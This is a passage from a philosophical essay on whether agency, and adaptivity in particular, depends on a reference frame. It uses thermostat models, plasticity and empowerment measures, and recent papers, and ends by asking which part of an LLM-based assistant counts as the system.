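$$y = 1 \text{ if } d < x < c, \text{ and } y = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

If $x$ starts above $d$, it moves to $c$ and stays there. If it starts below $d$, the boiler never comes on and $x$ drifts to $u$. The thermostat and the warmth of the room now depend on each other, and switching the boiler on helps to maintain them both. We can find the viability condition, $x > d$, from the equations alone. A householder would say that the goal is $c$, the number on the dial, but $x$ only has to stay above $d$ for the loop to continue.

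Taken literally, the definition therefore counts a thermostat, a boiler and a warm room together as an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues can't object that this system isn't alive or doesn't build its own parts, since they require neither. But they can object that the switch does the regulating by following a fixed rule, because they state in a footnote that regulation must come from the system as a whole and not from such a part. They admit that this requirement is hard to spell out. They are also unsure how it applies to reflexes, which work independently of the rest of the organism, so it may exclude too much. Under Barandiaran's restatement, machines can be excluded more simply, because they rely on people for their design and continued existence.

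A deeper problem appears if we describe the same model with $z = 1 - y$, so that $z$ is 1 when the boiler is off. The equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a(u - x) + b - bz.$$

If we remove the influence of $z$, the room heats up to $u + b/a$. Now the *cold* room seems to sustain itself, since a temperature below $d$ keeps $z$ at 1, and $z$ at 1 keeps the temperature below $d$. Both descriptions contain the same information and predict the same temperatures. Both also make $d$ a boundary between two ways of persisting, but they differ on which side counts as survival and which as death. They differ because "running down" depends on what we count as the absence of a process, and the equations don't specify this.

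In a real house, physics can settle the question, because the warm room needs a constant supply of fuel and the cold one needs none. In 2025, Barandiaran makes this explicit by looking for agents only among systems that stay far from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state that matter settles into without a supply of energy. Someone who can measure the flow of energy through a physical system can therefore apply the definition with less interpretation than someone who has only the equations. But this condition would exclude Beer's glider in the standard Game of Life, which can cross an empty grid forever without any supply of energy.

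## Adaptivity: what counts as a change in behaviour

A glider in the Game of Life does nothing different when its surroundings are about to destroy it. A thermostat responds when the room gets cold, but the rule linking its reading to its switch never changes. Abel and colleagues treat whether responding by a fixed rule counts as adapting as a matter of choice. A test for adaptivity has to specify which experiences matter, what counts as doing well and what counts as a change.

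### Adaptive to what?

*On the Definition of Adaptivity* (1963), a short note by the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, defines adaptivity relative to a family of inputs, $\Gamma$, that a system might face and a set, $W$, of acceptable levels of performance. The system is adaptive with respect to $\Gamma$ and $W$ if its performance falls within $W$ for every input in $\Gamma$.

In the thermostat model used earlier, $dx/dt = a(u - x) + by$, suppose that $b/a = 30$, so that a boiler running non-stop keeps the room 30 degrees warmer than the air outside. Suppose also that performance is acceptable if the room settles within one degree of 20. A thermostat set to 20 is adaptive with respect to outdoor temperatures from −11 to 21. Below that range the boiler can't heat the room enough, and above it the room is too warm even with the boiler off. A boiler that is stuck on is adaptive only with respect to outdoor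 temperatures from −11 to −9.

Zadeh concluded that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it is adaptive to. Even the stuck boiler counts as adaptive, because it copes with some outdoor temperatures. The working thermostat copes with all of those and many more, whether we allow two degrees of error or half a degree. The comparison changes only if we change the target. If the room should be at 40 degrees and it is 10 outside, the stuck boiler succeeds and the thermostat fails. Zadeh's standard of performance is therefore a norm, and everything that makes norms hard to pin down also affects adaptivity.

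Zadeh's definition doesn't require anything in the system to change. A deep cave that stays near 20 degrees all year meets the same standard as the thermostat without responding to anything. So the definition specifies what a system is adaptive to, but we still need an account of change.

### Searching over a set of behaviours

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines agents that never stop learning by comparing an agent with a chosen set of simpler behaviours.

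They treat an agent as a policy $\lambda$, which gives the probabilities of the next action for each history $h$ of actions and observations. A *basis*, $\Lambda_B$, is any non-empty set of policies. A *learning rule*, $\sigma$, picks one member of the basis for each history. The basis *generates* $\lambda$ in an environment $e$ if some learning rule satisfies

$$\lambda(h) = \sigma(h)(h)$$

for every history that can occur when $\lambda$ interacts with $e$. For example, "always on" and "always off" generate the thermostat, which we can describe as switching to "always on" whenever the room is cold. Abel and colleagues call this switching an implicit search over the basis, and they regard it as the behavioural signature of learning. The search stops if, after at least one possible history, the agent behaves like a single member of the basis forever. If this can never happen, it is a *continual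 learning agent* relative to that basis.

They prove (Theorem 3.1) that for any agent-environment pair $(\lambda, e)$, there are infinitely many bases $\Lambda_B$ such that (1) $\lambda \notin \Lambda_B$ and (2) $\Lambda_B$ generates $\{\lambda\}$ in $e$. In other words, whatever a system does, we can describe it as switching between *other* behaviours, and there are infinitely many sets of them to choose from.

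The proof numbers all the histories that can occur. One policy copies $\lambda$ on the even-numbered histories and does something else on the odd-numbered ones, and a second policy does the reverse. Neither is the same as $\lambda$, but switching between them reproduces it exactly. The same construction works with three policies, each copying $\lambda$ on a different third of the histories, and with any larger number.

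The 2025 paper cites this theorem to support the claim that a system can count as adaptive in one frame and not in another. The theorem doesn't quite establish this, because it doesn't show that the switching continues, but the missing step is easy to add.

- **Still changing:** sort the histories by length, so that one policy copies $\lambda$ at even steps and the other at odd steps. The system then has to switch at every step, so it never settles.
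- **Finished changing:** use one policy that copies $\lambda$ only at the first step and another that copies it at every later step. The system switches once and never again.

Every system therefore counts as a continual learner relative to one basis and not relative to another.

A broken thermostat that always sends "on" can count as an agent that never stops learning. One of Abel and colleagues' own examples contains two policies that alternate between two actions, one starting with the first action and the other with the second. Relative to these, the thermostat has to switch policies at every step to keep sending "on", and this switching counts as learning. That is absurd, because nothing the thermostat experiences makes any difference to it. The definition allows this because the learning rule may depend on how much time has passed as well as on what has happened.

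Abel and colleagues reply that an engineer who builds a neural network of a certain size has already picked out a natural basis, in which each member is one setting of the network's weights. They illustrate this with a program in a grid world that has ten versions, each with different walls and rewards. At each step, the world has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing version without warning. They ran two forms of the same learning algorithm, one of which gradually reduced the size of its updates to zero. Relative to the policies that both forms search over, only the one with shrinking updates eventually stops searching. Over 250 runs, the one that kept learning earned more reward, so in a case like this the definition marks a real difference between two programs.

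But the choice was easy because the experimenters knew how they had built the programs. For a system known only by its policy, they suggest preferring a basis with no redundant members. They also prove that this can leave more than one candidate, since "always on" and "always off" generate the same policies as the two alternating ones.

They do claim that the set of all *memoryless* rules, which respond only to the latest observation, is a natural basis that generates every policy and has no redundancy. This is wrong if there are two or more possible observations, because the constant rules, which are the memoryless rules that ignore even the latest observation, already generate every policy. The choice between these two sets affects whether the thermostat counts as learning. The thermostat is itself a memoryless rule, so it has nothing left to learn relative to the memoryless rules, but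 relative to the constant rules it keeps switching, and therefore learning, for as long as the room keeps warming and cooling.

### Three systems and three standards

A more intuitive approach is to ask what part of a system changes. Three systems to compare are the plain thermostat, a thermostat that learns when the household gets up and starts heating beforehand, and a language model whose weights stay fixed after training. If someone tells the model during a conversation that "blick" means "kettle", it will answer later questions about blicks correctly, although its weights have not changed.

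| System | Does its output change? | Does its response to the same latest input change? | Does the way it learns change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain thermostat | Yes | No | No |
| Schedule-learning thermostat | Yes | Yes: it now heats at 6 a.m. at a temperature it used to ignore | No |
| Language model with fixed weights | Yes | Yes: it answers the same question differently | Sometimes: a user can tell it to disregard later corrections |

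The plain thermostat is adaptive only if any change of output is enough. The schedule-learning thermostat still counts if the rule has to change, but not if the way it learns must change too.

Whether the language model's rule changes also depends on what we count as its input. The rule changes during a conversation if the input is only the latest message, but it never changes if the input is the whole conversation, because the same weights give the same probabilities for the same text. The schedule-learning thermostat also has a fixed rule if its input is the complete record of temperatures and dial settings. If a policy is a function of the entire history, as Abel and colleagues define it, no system can change its rule.

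Using only the latest input has the opposite problem. To avoid switching constantly, many thermostats turn on at 19.5 degrees and off at 20.5. At exactly 20 degrees, such a thermostat may be on or off, depending on which limit it reached last. Its response to the same reading therefore changes several times a day, but nobody would call this learning, since the thermostat just has one bit of memory. Lecture notes from Monash University describe the line between a change in a system's mechanisms and one that comes from its intrinsic dynamics as very fine.

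One way to draw the line is by speed. Suppose the thermostat's setting $c$ gradually moves toward $w$, the temperature the household keeps asking for:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = k(w - c).$$

We could treat $c$ as one more variable following a fixed law, or as part of a rule that changes with experience. If $k$ is a thousandth of $a$, the setting barely moves in the time the room takes to warm up, and it makes sense to call the change learning. If $k$ is about as large as $a$, there is no reason to separate the rule from the behaviour it governs. A researcher could calculate the ratio of $k$ to $a$ without knowing what the letters stand for, which is what Barandiaran and colleagues wanted from a finished definition. But someone still has to decide how small the ratio must be for the change to count as learning.

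### Measuring influence

Perhaps we don't need to decide which changes count, because we can measure how much a system's inputs influence its outputs. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* provides such a measure. Let $O_i$ be the reading at step $i$ and $A_i$ the output that follows it. The *directed information* from readings to outputs over $n$ steps is

$$I(O_{1:n} \to A_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(O_{1:i};\, A_i \mid A_{1:i-1}).$$

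Each term is the number of bits by which the readings so far reduce uncertainty about the next output, for someone who already knows all the earlier outputs. *Plasticity* is the largest value this can take across a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$, and *empowerment* is the largest value of the reverse influence across a set of agents $\Lambda$:

$$\mathfrak{P}(\lambda, \mathcal{E}) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} I(O \to A), \qquad \mathfrak{E}(\Lambda, e) = \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} I(A \to O).$$

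Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005 for agents that commit to a series of actions in advance, and Philippe Capdepuy extended it in 2011 to agents that respond as they go. The 2025 definitions also allow the readings and outputs to come from different periods, so one could measure how much last week's readings affect today's outputs. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) keeps the dependence on time windows and on a set of environments.

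If a room is equally likely to be cold or warm at each step, whatever happened before, the working thermostat has a plasticity of 1 bit per step. If the room is cold nine times out of ten, this falls to about 0.47 bits, because the readings are less informative. A thermostat that always sends "on" scores zero in every environment, which avoids the absurd result that a broken thermostat never stops learning. The same is true of any system whose outputs depend only on the time or on its own earlier outputs.

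It is also the best evidence that adaptivity can be objective. Plasticity never falls when one adds environments to the set, so one can include all of them. Whether the result is above zero then depends only on the system and on what counts as its inputs and outputs. A thermostat whose readings can affect its switch differs from one whose readings can't, regardless of what anyone finds interesting about them.

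A system that responds to its inputs can still have zero plasticity in a particular environment. In the earlier example of a room that gains a degree when the boiler is on and loses one when it is off, the working thermostat has zero plasticity. It responds to every reading, but its own past outputs determine the next reading. Every system has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment. According to the paper, this is because such an environment couldn't have turned out differently, so there are no alternatives for the system to respond to. Researchers who study learning programs usually create alternatives, for example by shuffling the labels on images or switching to a new video game. The score then describes how the program responds to the changes they chose.

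The paper proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. In poker, for instance, the influence of Bob's moves on Alice's is both Bob's empowerment and Alice's plasticity. It also follows that a deterministic agent, taken by itself, has zero empowerment in every environment. Anyone who knows a deterministic thermostat's past readings can work out what it did, so its outputs provide no further information about the next reading. The paper tentatively suggests that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. Applied to individual systems, this criterion would exclude every deterministic thermostat and chess computer.

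Empowerment is above zero if we instead consider all the controllers that someone could connect to the boiler, because some of them would switch it unpredictably and the room's temperature would change in response. But the score then describes what the switch makes possible, so a broken thermostat gets the same score as a working one. The paper distinguishes actual from potential influence and allows either reading.

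The two quantities also limit each other. If there are two possible readings and two possible outputs, an agent's plasticity and empowerment over the same $n$ steps can't add up to more than $n$ bits. The paper illustrates the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can learn from the light but can't control it. In the room at the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse can learn nothing from the light except what it has just done itself. How adaptive the mouse appears therefore depends on which room it is in.

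These measures also leave open which of the three standards in the table to use. The paper notes that one can measure the influence of observations on an agent's policy or internal state instead of its actions. Suppose a household is equally likely to get up at 6 or at 7, and the schedule-learning thermostat stores the right time after a week. The week's observations then have 1 bit of influence on its stored rule and none on the plain thermostat's. A conversation has a great deal of influence on a language model's record of it, but none on the model's weights. Each of these numbers is a fact, but someone has to choose which one measures adaptivity.

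Adaptivity was supposed to relate to the goal, but these measures of influence leave the goal out, so they don't show whether a change is for the better. A thermostat wired backwards, so that it heats a warm room and lets a cold one freeze, still has a plasticity of 1 bit per step in the room that is randomly cold or warm. A wind chime may be more plastic than either thermostat.

### Keeping away from the edge

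Ezequiel Di Paolo, who later co-wrote the 2009 definition of agency, proposed in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005) that the goal should come from the system itself. His standard is the limits set by the system's own viability conditions. A system is adaptive if, when it gets close enough to one of these limits, it can distinguish changes that lead toward the limit from changes that lead away, and acts to turn the first kind into the second.

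The protocell described earlier grows as long as more than half of its molecules complete the reaction cycle. If the proportion falls from 80% to 60%, the protocell is closer to death but still growing. A protocell that merely maintains itself carries on as before until the proportion drops below half and it begins to shrink. An adaptive one would respond at 60%, for example by making its membrane less leaky. Di Paolo thought that self-production was not enough for the kind of norms organisms have because it is all-or-nothing, and so provides no sense in which things can be getting worse for a system that is still alive.

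Di Paolo's definition excludes the wind chime and the backwards thermostat, and it replaces Zadeh's set of acceptable performances with one that no engineer has to supply. But it requires a system to regulate itself only in some circumstances, so we still have to make a version of Zadeh's other choice and say which circumstances the system is adaptive to. A bacterium, for example, can escape from a shortage of sugar but not from boiling water.

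A bacterium detects whether conditions are improving by comparing the present concentration of a chemical with the concentration a few seconds ago. The plain thermostat makes no such comparison. Even the version whose electronics fail in the cold turns the boiler on at 12 degrees whether the room is cooling or warming. But an engineer could easily add a sensor for the rate of change, and then the only reason to deny that the thermostat is adaptive would be that it doesn't maintain itself. The same reason rules out the schedule-learning thermostat and the language model, since what they learn does nothing to keep them in existence. By this standard, a model that can pick up a new word from a single sentence is less adaptive than a bacterium. This is an odd conclusion about learning, though a reasonable one about self-preservation, which suggests that "adaptivity" is being used for both capacities.

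The Monash notes, which draw on a master's course that Di Paolo taught at the University of Sussex, state that adaptivity depends on the observer who chooses the scale and granularity of description. For example, the bacterium *E. coli* alternates between swimming straight and tumbling from one second to the next. Over a minute or so, its receptors adjust to the surrounding concentration of a chemical, so the same amount has a different effect on it. Over a longer period, it drifts toward food as if it were following one fixed rule. The description we choose determines whether its rule counts as changing, but not whether it was running out of food and then found some. Adaptivity as the notes describe it therefore depends on the description, not on anyone's interests, and Di Paolo's standard reduces this dependence without removing it.

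## From the four features to agency: does observer-dependence follow?

Testing for each of the four features requires a choice. Abel and colleagues need only a couple of sentences to get from there to agency as a whole. Their argument has this form:

1. Whether a system has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal and adapts depends, in each case, on a commitment in the reference frame.
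2. A system is an agent if and only if it has all four features.
3. Therefore, whether a system is an agent depends on the reference frame.

### The missing step

The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone, because a conjunction can keep its truth value when the truth values of its parts change. The broken thermostat, for example, sends "on" whatever its thermometer reads. Suppose Ann and Ben both accept that it has a boundary and is the source of its instruction. Ann accepts any goal that fits a system's behaviour, but says that a system adapts only if its readings influence its output. For Ann, the thermostat has a goal but doesn't adapt. Ben accepts a goal only if it comes from what the system needs to go on existing, but he counts any switching among simpler behaviours as adapting, however oddly someone has chosen those behaviours. For Ben, the thermostat has no goal but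 adapts at every step. They disagree about both features, but each finds one of them missing, so they agree that the thermostat is not an agent.

So the argument requires two admissible frames that differ on whether the system has all four features. These are easy to find if we can combine the commitments freely and if some set of choices gives the system all four features. We can use those choices for one frame, then form the other by replacing one of them with a stricter choice that the system doesn't satisfy.

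Abel and colleagues' main claim covers the agency of any system, but they don't show that every system meets these conditions. They claim that normativity is frame-dependent for "nearly all" systems and adaptivity for "many", but for the source of action they claim only that "there exist cases". A rock is a counterexample if we use Kenton and colleagues' procedure to test for the source of action, since the procedure finds no agent in a rock whichever variables we include. The rock is then not an agent in any frame, however permissive our test for goals. Barandiaran and colleagues could also deny that the commitments can be chosen independently. On their account, identifying a self-maintaining network fixes both its boundary and its norms, so we can't then choose a test for goals separately.

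For the working thermostat, though, a suitable pair of frames exists.

| Feature | Frame 1 | Frame 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individuality | The box on the wall: yes | The box on the wall: yes |
| Source of action | The bend of the metal strip, with the boiler's heat as a condition it can change: yes | The same: yes |
| Normativity | A goal that predicts the switch better than guessing does: yes | The same: yes |
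| Adaptivity | Any change in output that a reading causes: yes | Only a change in the rule that links reading to output: no |
| Agent? | Yes | No |

The boundary is the same in both columns, so the disagreement can't come from the frames being about different systems. Researchers also take both options in the adaptivity row seriously. Abel and colleagues mention both, and Kagan and colleagues insist on the second.

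The two frames can disagree about whether a system adapts even when both use "adapts" in the same sense. This differs from a botanist calling a tomato a fruit and a cook calling it a vegetable, where the two are using the words in different senses. Let "adapts" mean that the system's response to the same input changes with experience. As we saw in the previous section, a thermostat that turns on at 19.5 degrees and off at 20.5 then adapts if its input is the latest reading, but not if its input is the whole record of readings. If we keep the first three rows of the table as they are, this thermostat is an agent under the first description of its input but not under the second.

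Both descriptions have drawbacks, but neither is a mistake, so the argument works for some systems even after we set aside differences in meaning.

### In every frame, in some, or in none

The thermostat is an agent relative to Frame 1 and not relative to Frame 2. Both statements are true, and someone who prefers Frame 2 can check the first as easily as anyone else. Neither mentions what an observer wants or knows. To conclude that agency is observer-dependent, one would have to add that only an observer's interests can determine which frame to use. Abel and colleagues come close to adding this when they call the commitments arbitrary, but they don't argue for it separately.

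We can also classify systems by whether they are agents in all admissible frames, in some but not all, or in none. Philosophers treat vague words in a similar way. A man with no hair is bald wherever we reasonably draw the line, while a man with thinning hair is bald only on some ways of drawing it. If Frames 1 and 2 are both admissible, the thermostat is an agent in some frames but not all. This classification doesn't depend on picking a frame, so it would give defenders of an objective definition much of what they want.

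Whether a system is an agent in every frame, or in some frame, depends on which frames are admissible. If we admit a frame that records only a mouse's choices and the scratches its claws leave on the ice, neither the mouse nor much else will be an agent in every frame. If we admit every goal that fits a system's behaviour and every way of dividing behaviour into simpler parts, far too many systems will be agents in some frame. We can reject the first frame because it leaves out the cheese, and adding that information reveals that the mouse was an agent all along. We need some other reason to reject frames that admit silly goals, since they aren't missing any information.

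### What physics has

Velocity, which is also relative to a frame, is the obvious comparison. Suppose a train travels at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and a car drives alongside it at a steady 60. Someone in the car can find the train's speed relative to the car by subtraction:

$$v' = v - V = 100 - 60 = 40.$$

When the train brakes, a person beside the track sees its speed fall from 100 to 90, and the person in the car sees it fall from 40 to 30. They disagree about its speed but agree about how quickly it is slowing down. At speeds close to that of light, subtracting speeds no longer works, and observers also disagree about distances and times. But all observers who move steadily agree on the quantity $c^2\Delta t^2 - \Delta x^2$, where $\Delta t$ and $\Delta x$ are the time and distance between two events and $c$ is the speed of light. Physicists can also test whether a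 frame belongs in the comparison by checking that an object that nothing pushes or pulls keeps a constant velocity in it.

The theory of agency has some useful partial results, but no rule for converting a verdict about agency from one frame to another. A system that changes its rule in response to its readings also counts as adapting in Frame 1, provided the change ever shows in its output, so a "yes" in Frame 2 carries over to Frame 1, but a "no" doesn't. If we swap the roles of agent and environment, plasticity and empowerment change places exactly. The average reward of a fixed policy is the same wherever we draw the boundary.

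Abel and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They give no formal definition of a frame, though they suspect researchers already have the building blocks for one, and they say it is unclear which principles for selecting a frame are defensible. Without a definition that settles what counts as a frame, nobody can prove that a quantity is the same in all frames.

They do suggest developing Dennett's intentional stance into a principle for selecting frames, which would favour the frame with the most predictive or explanatory power. This could settle many choices. It would favour variables that include the cheese over variables that include only scratches, and goals that help to predict behaviour over goals that someone has copied from it. But Frames 1 and 2 differ only in what counts as adapting, and they predict exactly the same switch positions. Predictive power therefore gives no reason to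 prefer either frame, and the thermostat's status depends on that choice alone. Explanatory power might distinguish them, but only once someone has specified what needs explaining.

The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with the word "arbitrary". If there is a good principle for choosing frames, the choice isn't arbitrary, and the main claim is then only that we have to find the right frame before we can measure agency.

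### Does the argument prove too much?

Almost every scientific description requires someone to choose variables and boundaries. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) point out that we can describe a heart as a pump, an organ that releases hormones or an electrical oscillator, and that having several descriptions doesn't make the heart a creation of observers. Likewise, needing to choose a description isn't enough to make agency unreal.

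This is a good reply to anyone who infers observer-dependence from frame-dependence. It is less effective against Abel and colleagues, who can agree that other properties are frame-dependent without weakening their position. Also, a heart can be both a pump and an oscillator, but a thermostat can't both be an agent and not be one unless we say relative to what. Abel and colleagues blur this difference when they compare frames to the neuroscientist David Marr's levels for studying vision: the hardware, the algorithm and the task. Accounts at Marr's levels answer different questions and can all be true together, whereas Frames 1 and 2 give different answers to the same question unless we specify the frame.

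The length of a coastline is a closer comparison. The measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter, because a short ruler follows small inlets that a long one skips. Geographers who disagree about the length can settle the matter by stating the ruler they used. They can also measure how quickly the length grows as the ruler shrinks, since it grows faster for a jagged coast than for a smooth one. Researchers could study agency in the same way, by recording how the verdict on whether a system is an agent changes as they vary the frame. A system for which the verdict rarely changes would differ measurably from a thermostat, even if the verdict on each still depended on the frame.

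### Ball against DiFrisco and Gawne

Biologists also disagree about whether agency is a real property of organisms. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, argue that it is a concept "without a research program". In their view, a bacterium's tendency to find food is an adaptation that natural selection explains, and calling it agency adds only a psychological word. They also argue that behaviour doesn't determine an organism's goal. Animals reliably die, for example, but nobody concludes that death is their goal. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) reports DiFrisco's view that one can't test whether organisms devise their own goals unless they can report their mental states. The essay also quotes the philosopher Samir Okasha, who distinguishes organisms that are agents from those that only behave as if they were, and suspects that "agency" is often a fancy word for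 flexible behaviour.

In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball replied that this is a category error. He argues that agency is a phenomenon for scientists to explain, not a rival to explanations by natural selection or mechanisms. One could equally ask what "melting" explains that a full account of water molecules and their bonds does not. Natural selection explains why foxes chase hares, but doesn't predict when a particular hare will turn, which depends on how tired it is, how close the fox is and what the ground is like. Ball thinks a theory of agency should explain how organisms combine such information and choose between conflicting goals.

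Ball's examples suggest that agency could be both real and frame-dependent. Melting, for instance, appears only in a description of many water molecules together, because a single molecule can't melt. An earlier review by Ball, published by the John Templeton Foundation (2023), treats agency as a real biological phenomenon comparable to immunity or metabolism. Abel and colleagues cite that review in support of their own definition. This is consistent, because they can agree that organisms have agency and add that measuring it requires specifying a frame.

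One weakness of the comparison with melting is that chemists agree on how to tell whether ice has melted, but biologists don't agree on how to tell whether something has agency. Henry Potter, who works on the subject with the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, told Quanta Magazine that the main way to make agency a scientific concept would be to develop indicators for measuring its different dimensions. Until someone does, Ball's argument shows that agency can be real even if mechanisms fully explain it, but we can't use it to determine which systems have agency.

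Ball and his opponents also disagree about a film that the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made in 1944, in which viewers describe simple moving shapes as chasing or fleeing. DiFrisco and Gawne use a version with a virus and a bacterium to illustrate how readily people see purposes that aren't there. Ball answers that the viewers are right about the purpose and may be wrong only about its location, because the animators planned every movement. The same could be true of the thermostat. Someone who attributes a goal to it may have detected a real goal that belongs to the householder. The attribution would then be partly wrong, which it couldn't be if attributing a goal were enough to create one.

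Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, distinguish whether something is a candidate for having goals from whether it is useful to explain it by goals. They note that such explanations can be shorter and need less computation than a step-by-step account of the mechanism. Their usefulness will therefore differ between a biologist with a notebook and one with a supercomputer, but whether the system is a candidate for having goals need not. Much of DiFrisco and Gawne's case is about usefulness, so someone could accept it and still hold that a bacterium has goals.

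### A frame that the system supplies

If someone has to choose a frame, perhaps the system itself can. In *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*, Winning (2019) assumes that agents are real and not just useful fictions, but also that no single way of separating agents from everything else is correct from every perspective. These assumptions seem to conflict, and Winning reconciles them by proposing that an agent is real relative to its own perspective.

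A system has a perspective in this sense if it consistently responds to some differences and ignores others, so it doesn't need a mind. An enzyme, for example, binds to one kind of molecule and triggers the same reaction in each, despite slight variations in shape. It therefore sorts molecules into two kinds, whether or not a biologist names them. Winning accepts that a perspective needs some foundation, since a system can't bring itself into existence by having one. The foundation is a real pattern in Dennett's sense, which exists before anything, including the system, classifies it.

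*Internal perspectivalism* (Winning, 2020) applies the idea to norms. Suppose that natural selection has tuned the hearing of some mice to the sounds hawks make, and that a mutation then makes the hawks almost silent at those frequencies. If a mouse misses a silent hawk, its hearing is malfunctioning if its function is to detect hawks, but not if its function is to detect sounds at those frequencies. The history of selection fits both descriptions. Winning compares this with a factory in which some robots do the work and others inspect them, sending any that fail for repair. What the inspectors treat as a failure sets the standard for the factory, even if nobody is watching. Similarly, certain proteins in cells detect misfolded proteins and set off a response. The cell itself therefore distinguishes success from failure, and no biologist has to choose the level of detail at which it does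 so.

This is the most direct answer to the problem of frame selection, but it doesn't remove every choice. No two molecules interact with an enzyme in exactly the same way, so someone has to decide how small a difference must be for the enzyme to count as ignoring it. The choice hardly matters if the molecules that react are very different from those that don't, because almost any threshold will give the same two groups. It matters more for an enzyme that works well on one molecule and fairly well on another. A system's perspective also supplies only part of a frame. The inspecting proteins provide a norm, but nothing in the cell determines whether a change in output without a change in rule counts as adapting.

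Winning's verdict on the thermostat depends on its design. An analog thermostat that works by simple feedback has no categories of its own, so its user does the controlling. The thermostat discussed here, however, has a switch that treats 15 and 19 degrees alike, which looks like a simple way of sorting temperatures into cold and warm. It may therefore have a minimal perspective. Winning would still deny that it is an agent, because an agent must prefer one state of affairs to another and represent the preferred state separately from the means of reaching it.

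### A hierarchy of information processing

Two recent papers propose criteria that are supposed to hold whoever is looking. Kagan and colleagues, who object that frame-dependence would prevent agency from being an objective feature, offer a necessary condition for it. They divide systems into three classes. A Class I system has no memory and passes on its input without changing it in kind, apart from scaling it and adding noise. A Class II system transforms its input by a fixed rule and may have a memory. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes as a result of what the system has done:

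$$R_t = T_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t, \qquad T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t).$$

Here $I_t$ is the input, $R_t$ the output, $T_t$ the current rule, $\varepsilon_t$ noise and $G$ the way the rule changes. Only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

Kagan and colleagues simulated one device of each class. The first was a thermostatic switch, the second was an ideal memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received before), and the third was a memristor that also slowly adjusts its own sensitivity. They fed each device a wave whose frequency rose from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second, and measured how strongly the output followed the input in overlapping windows of about four seconds. The strength stayed constant for the switch, settled to a constant for the ideal memristor and rose markedly for the self-adjusting one. Anyone who repeats the measurement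 with the same settings should get the same result, but Kagan and colleagues warn that too long a window can average out the change they are looking for.

Their treatment of thermostats is less satisfactory. They place "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, although engineers use "bang-bang" to mean on/off control. A thermostat that outputs "on" at every temperature below 20 degrees does more than scale its input, so it fits their description of Class II better. And in their simulation, a timer flips the thermostat's switch regardless of the input, which would make a real thermostat useless.

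A more serious problem is that the equations for Class III also fit the thermostat that turns on at 19.5 degrees and off at 20.5. Suppose it has two rules:

- **Rule A:** be on if the temperature is below 20.5, and otherwise off.
- **Rule B:** be on if the temperature is below 19.5, and otherwise off.

The system uses Rule A after the output "on" and Rule B after "off", so its output determines its next rule, as the second equation requires. One could also describe it as having a single fixed rule and one bit of memory, which would put it in Class II.

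Kagan and colleagues use this kind of redescription themselves to keep the ordinary memristor in Class II, saying that its resistance changes but the form of its law does not. The same is true of the self-adjusting memristor, because its sensitivity also changes according to fixed equations. They could reply that its sensitivity changes much more slowly than its internal state, which is a real difference between the two devices. But someone must then decide how slow a change has to be to count as a change of rule. The hierarchy is a good way to state the strict option in the table's adaptivity row, but it remains frame-dependent.

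### Surviving a change of labels

Ma and Kanai write about consciousness rather than agency, but one of their criteria closely resembles Barandiaran and colleagues' wish for a definition that works on a model without labels. They require a property to stay the same when someone renames a system's variables without changing its dynamics or its responses to intervention. A triangle, for instance, keeps its angles if we swap the names of the x-axis and the y-axis. By contrast, the same sequence of voltages could represent Beethoven's Fifth or a list of stock prices, and nothing in the circuit makes either reading more correct.

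When we applied the 2009 definition to the thermostat whose electronics fail in the cold, renaming the boiler's two states was enough to change whether the warm room or the cold room seemed to maintain itself. By Ma and Kanai's standard, neither result is a property of the system those equations describe. Only a model that also includes the flow of energy gives the same result after the renaming.

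Ma and Kanai's second criterion requires that a system's variables constrain one another, and that the system respond in a characteristic way when someone intervenes on them. Their example is a bimetallic strip, the part that bends with the temperature in many older thermostats. The strip passes the test for labels, since it bends whatever we call it, but it fails the second criterion because a simple description of it has only one variable. If we widen the boundary to include the boiler and the room, the strip and the temperature affect each other, so the larger system at least partly meets the criterion.

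They accept that researchers have to choose a boundary, a set of variables and a range of interventions, and they don't claim that a system can make these choices itself. But they deny that the choices are arbitrary in the way that labels are, because someone who divides a system badly will predict effects that don't occur when an experimenter intervenes. This is a strong reply to Abel and colleagues' use of "arbitrary" for boundaries and causal variables. It doesn't help with the adaptivity row of the table, because no intervention on the thermostat could show that one of the two standards is mistaken. Renaming the variables doesn't help either, because the verdicts under Frames 1 and 2 stay the same whatever the labels, and so they still conflict.

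## Whether AI systems need an observer-independent definition

Companies now sell AI systems as "agents", but many people who work with these systems can do so without knowing whether they are agents, just as a householder can repair a thermostat without knowing whether it is one. Whether they need an observer-independent definition may depend on what they want to do: measure a system's abilities, judge its risks, regulate it or decide how to treat it.

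### Which part is the system?

Suppose a company sells a heating assistant that runs on a language model. The assistant reads the thermometer, turns the boiler on and off, checks the forecast and keeps notes on what the household likes. In a large building, several copies share the work: one follows the weather while another runs the boiler. Someone who asks whether the assistant is an agent could mean at least four things by "the assistant".

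| Candidate | What it includes | What can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weights | The file of numbers that training produced | Nothing, until someone retrains the model |
| One conversation | The weights, running on one record of messages | The record, until the conversation ends |
| The deployed assistant | The model with its instructions, tools and notes | The notes, which can affect its behaviour for months |
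| The team | Several copies and the messages between them | The notes, and how the copies divide the work |

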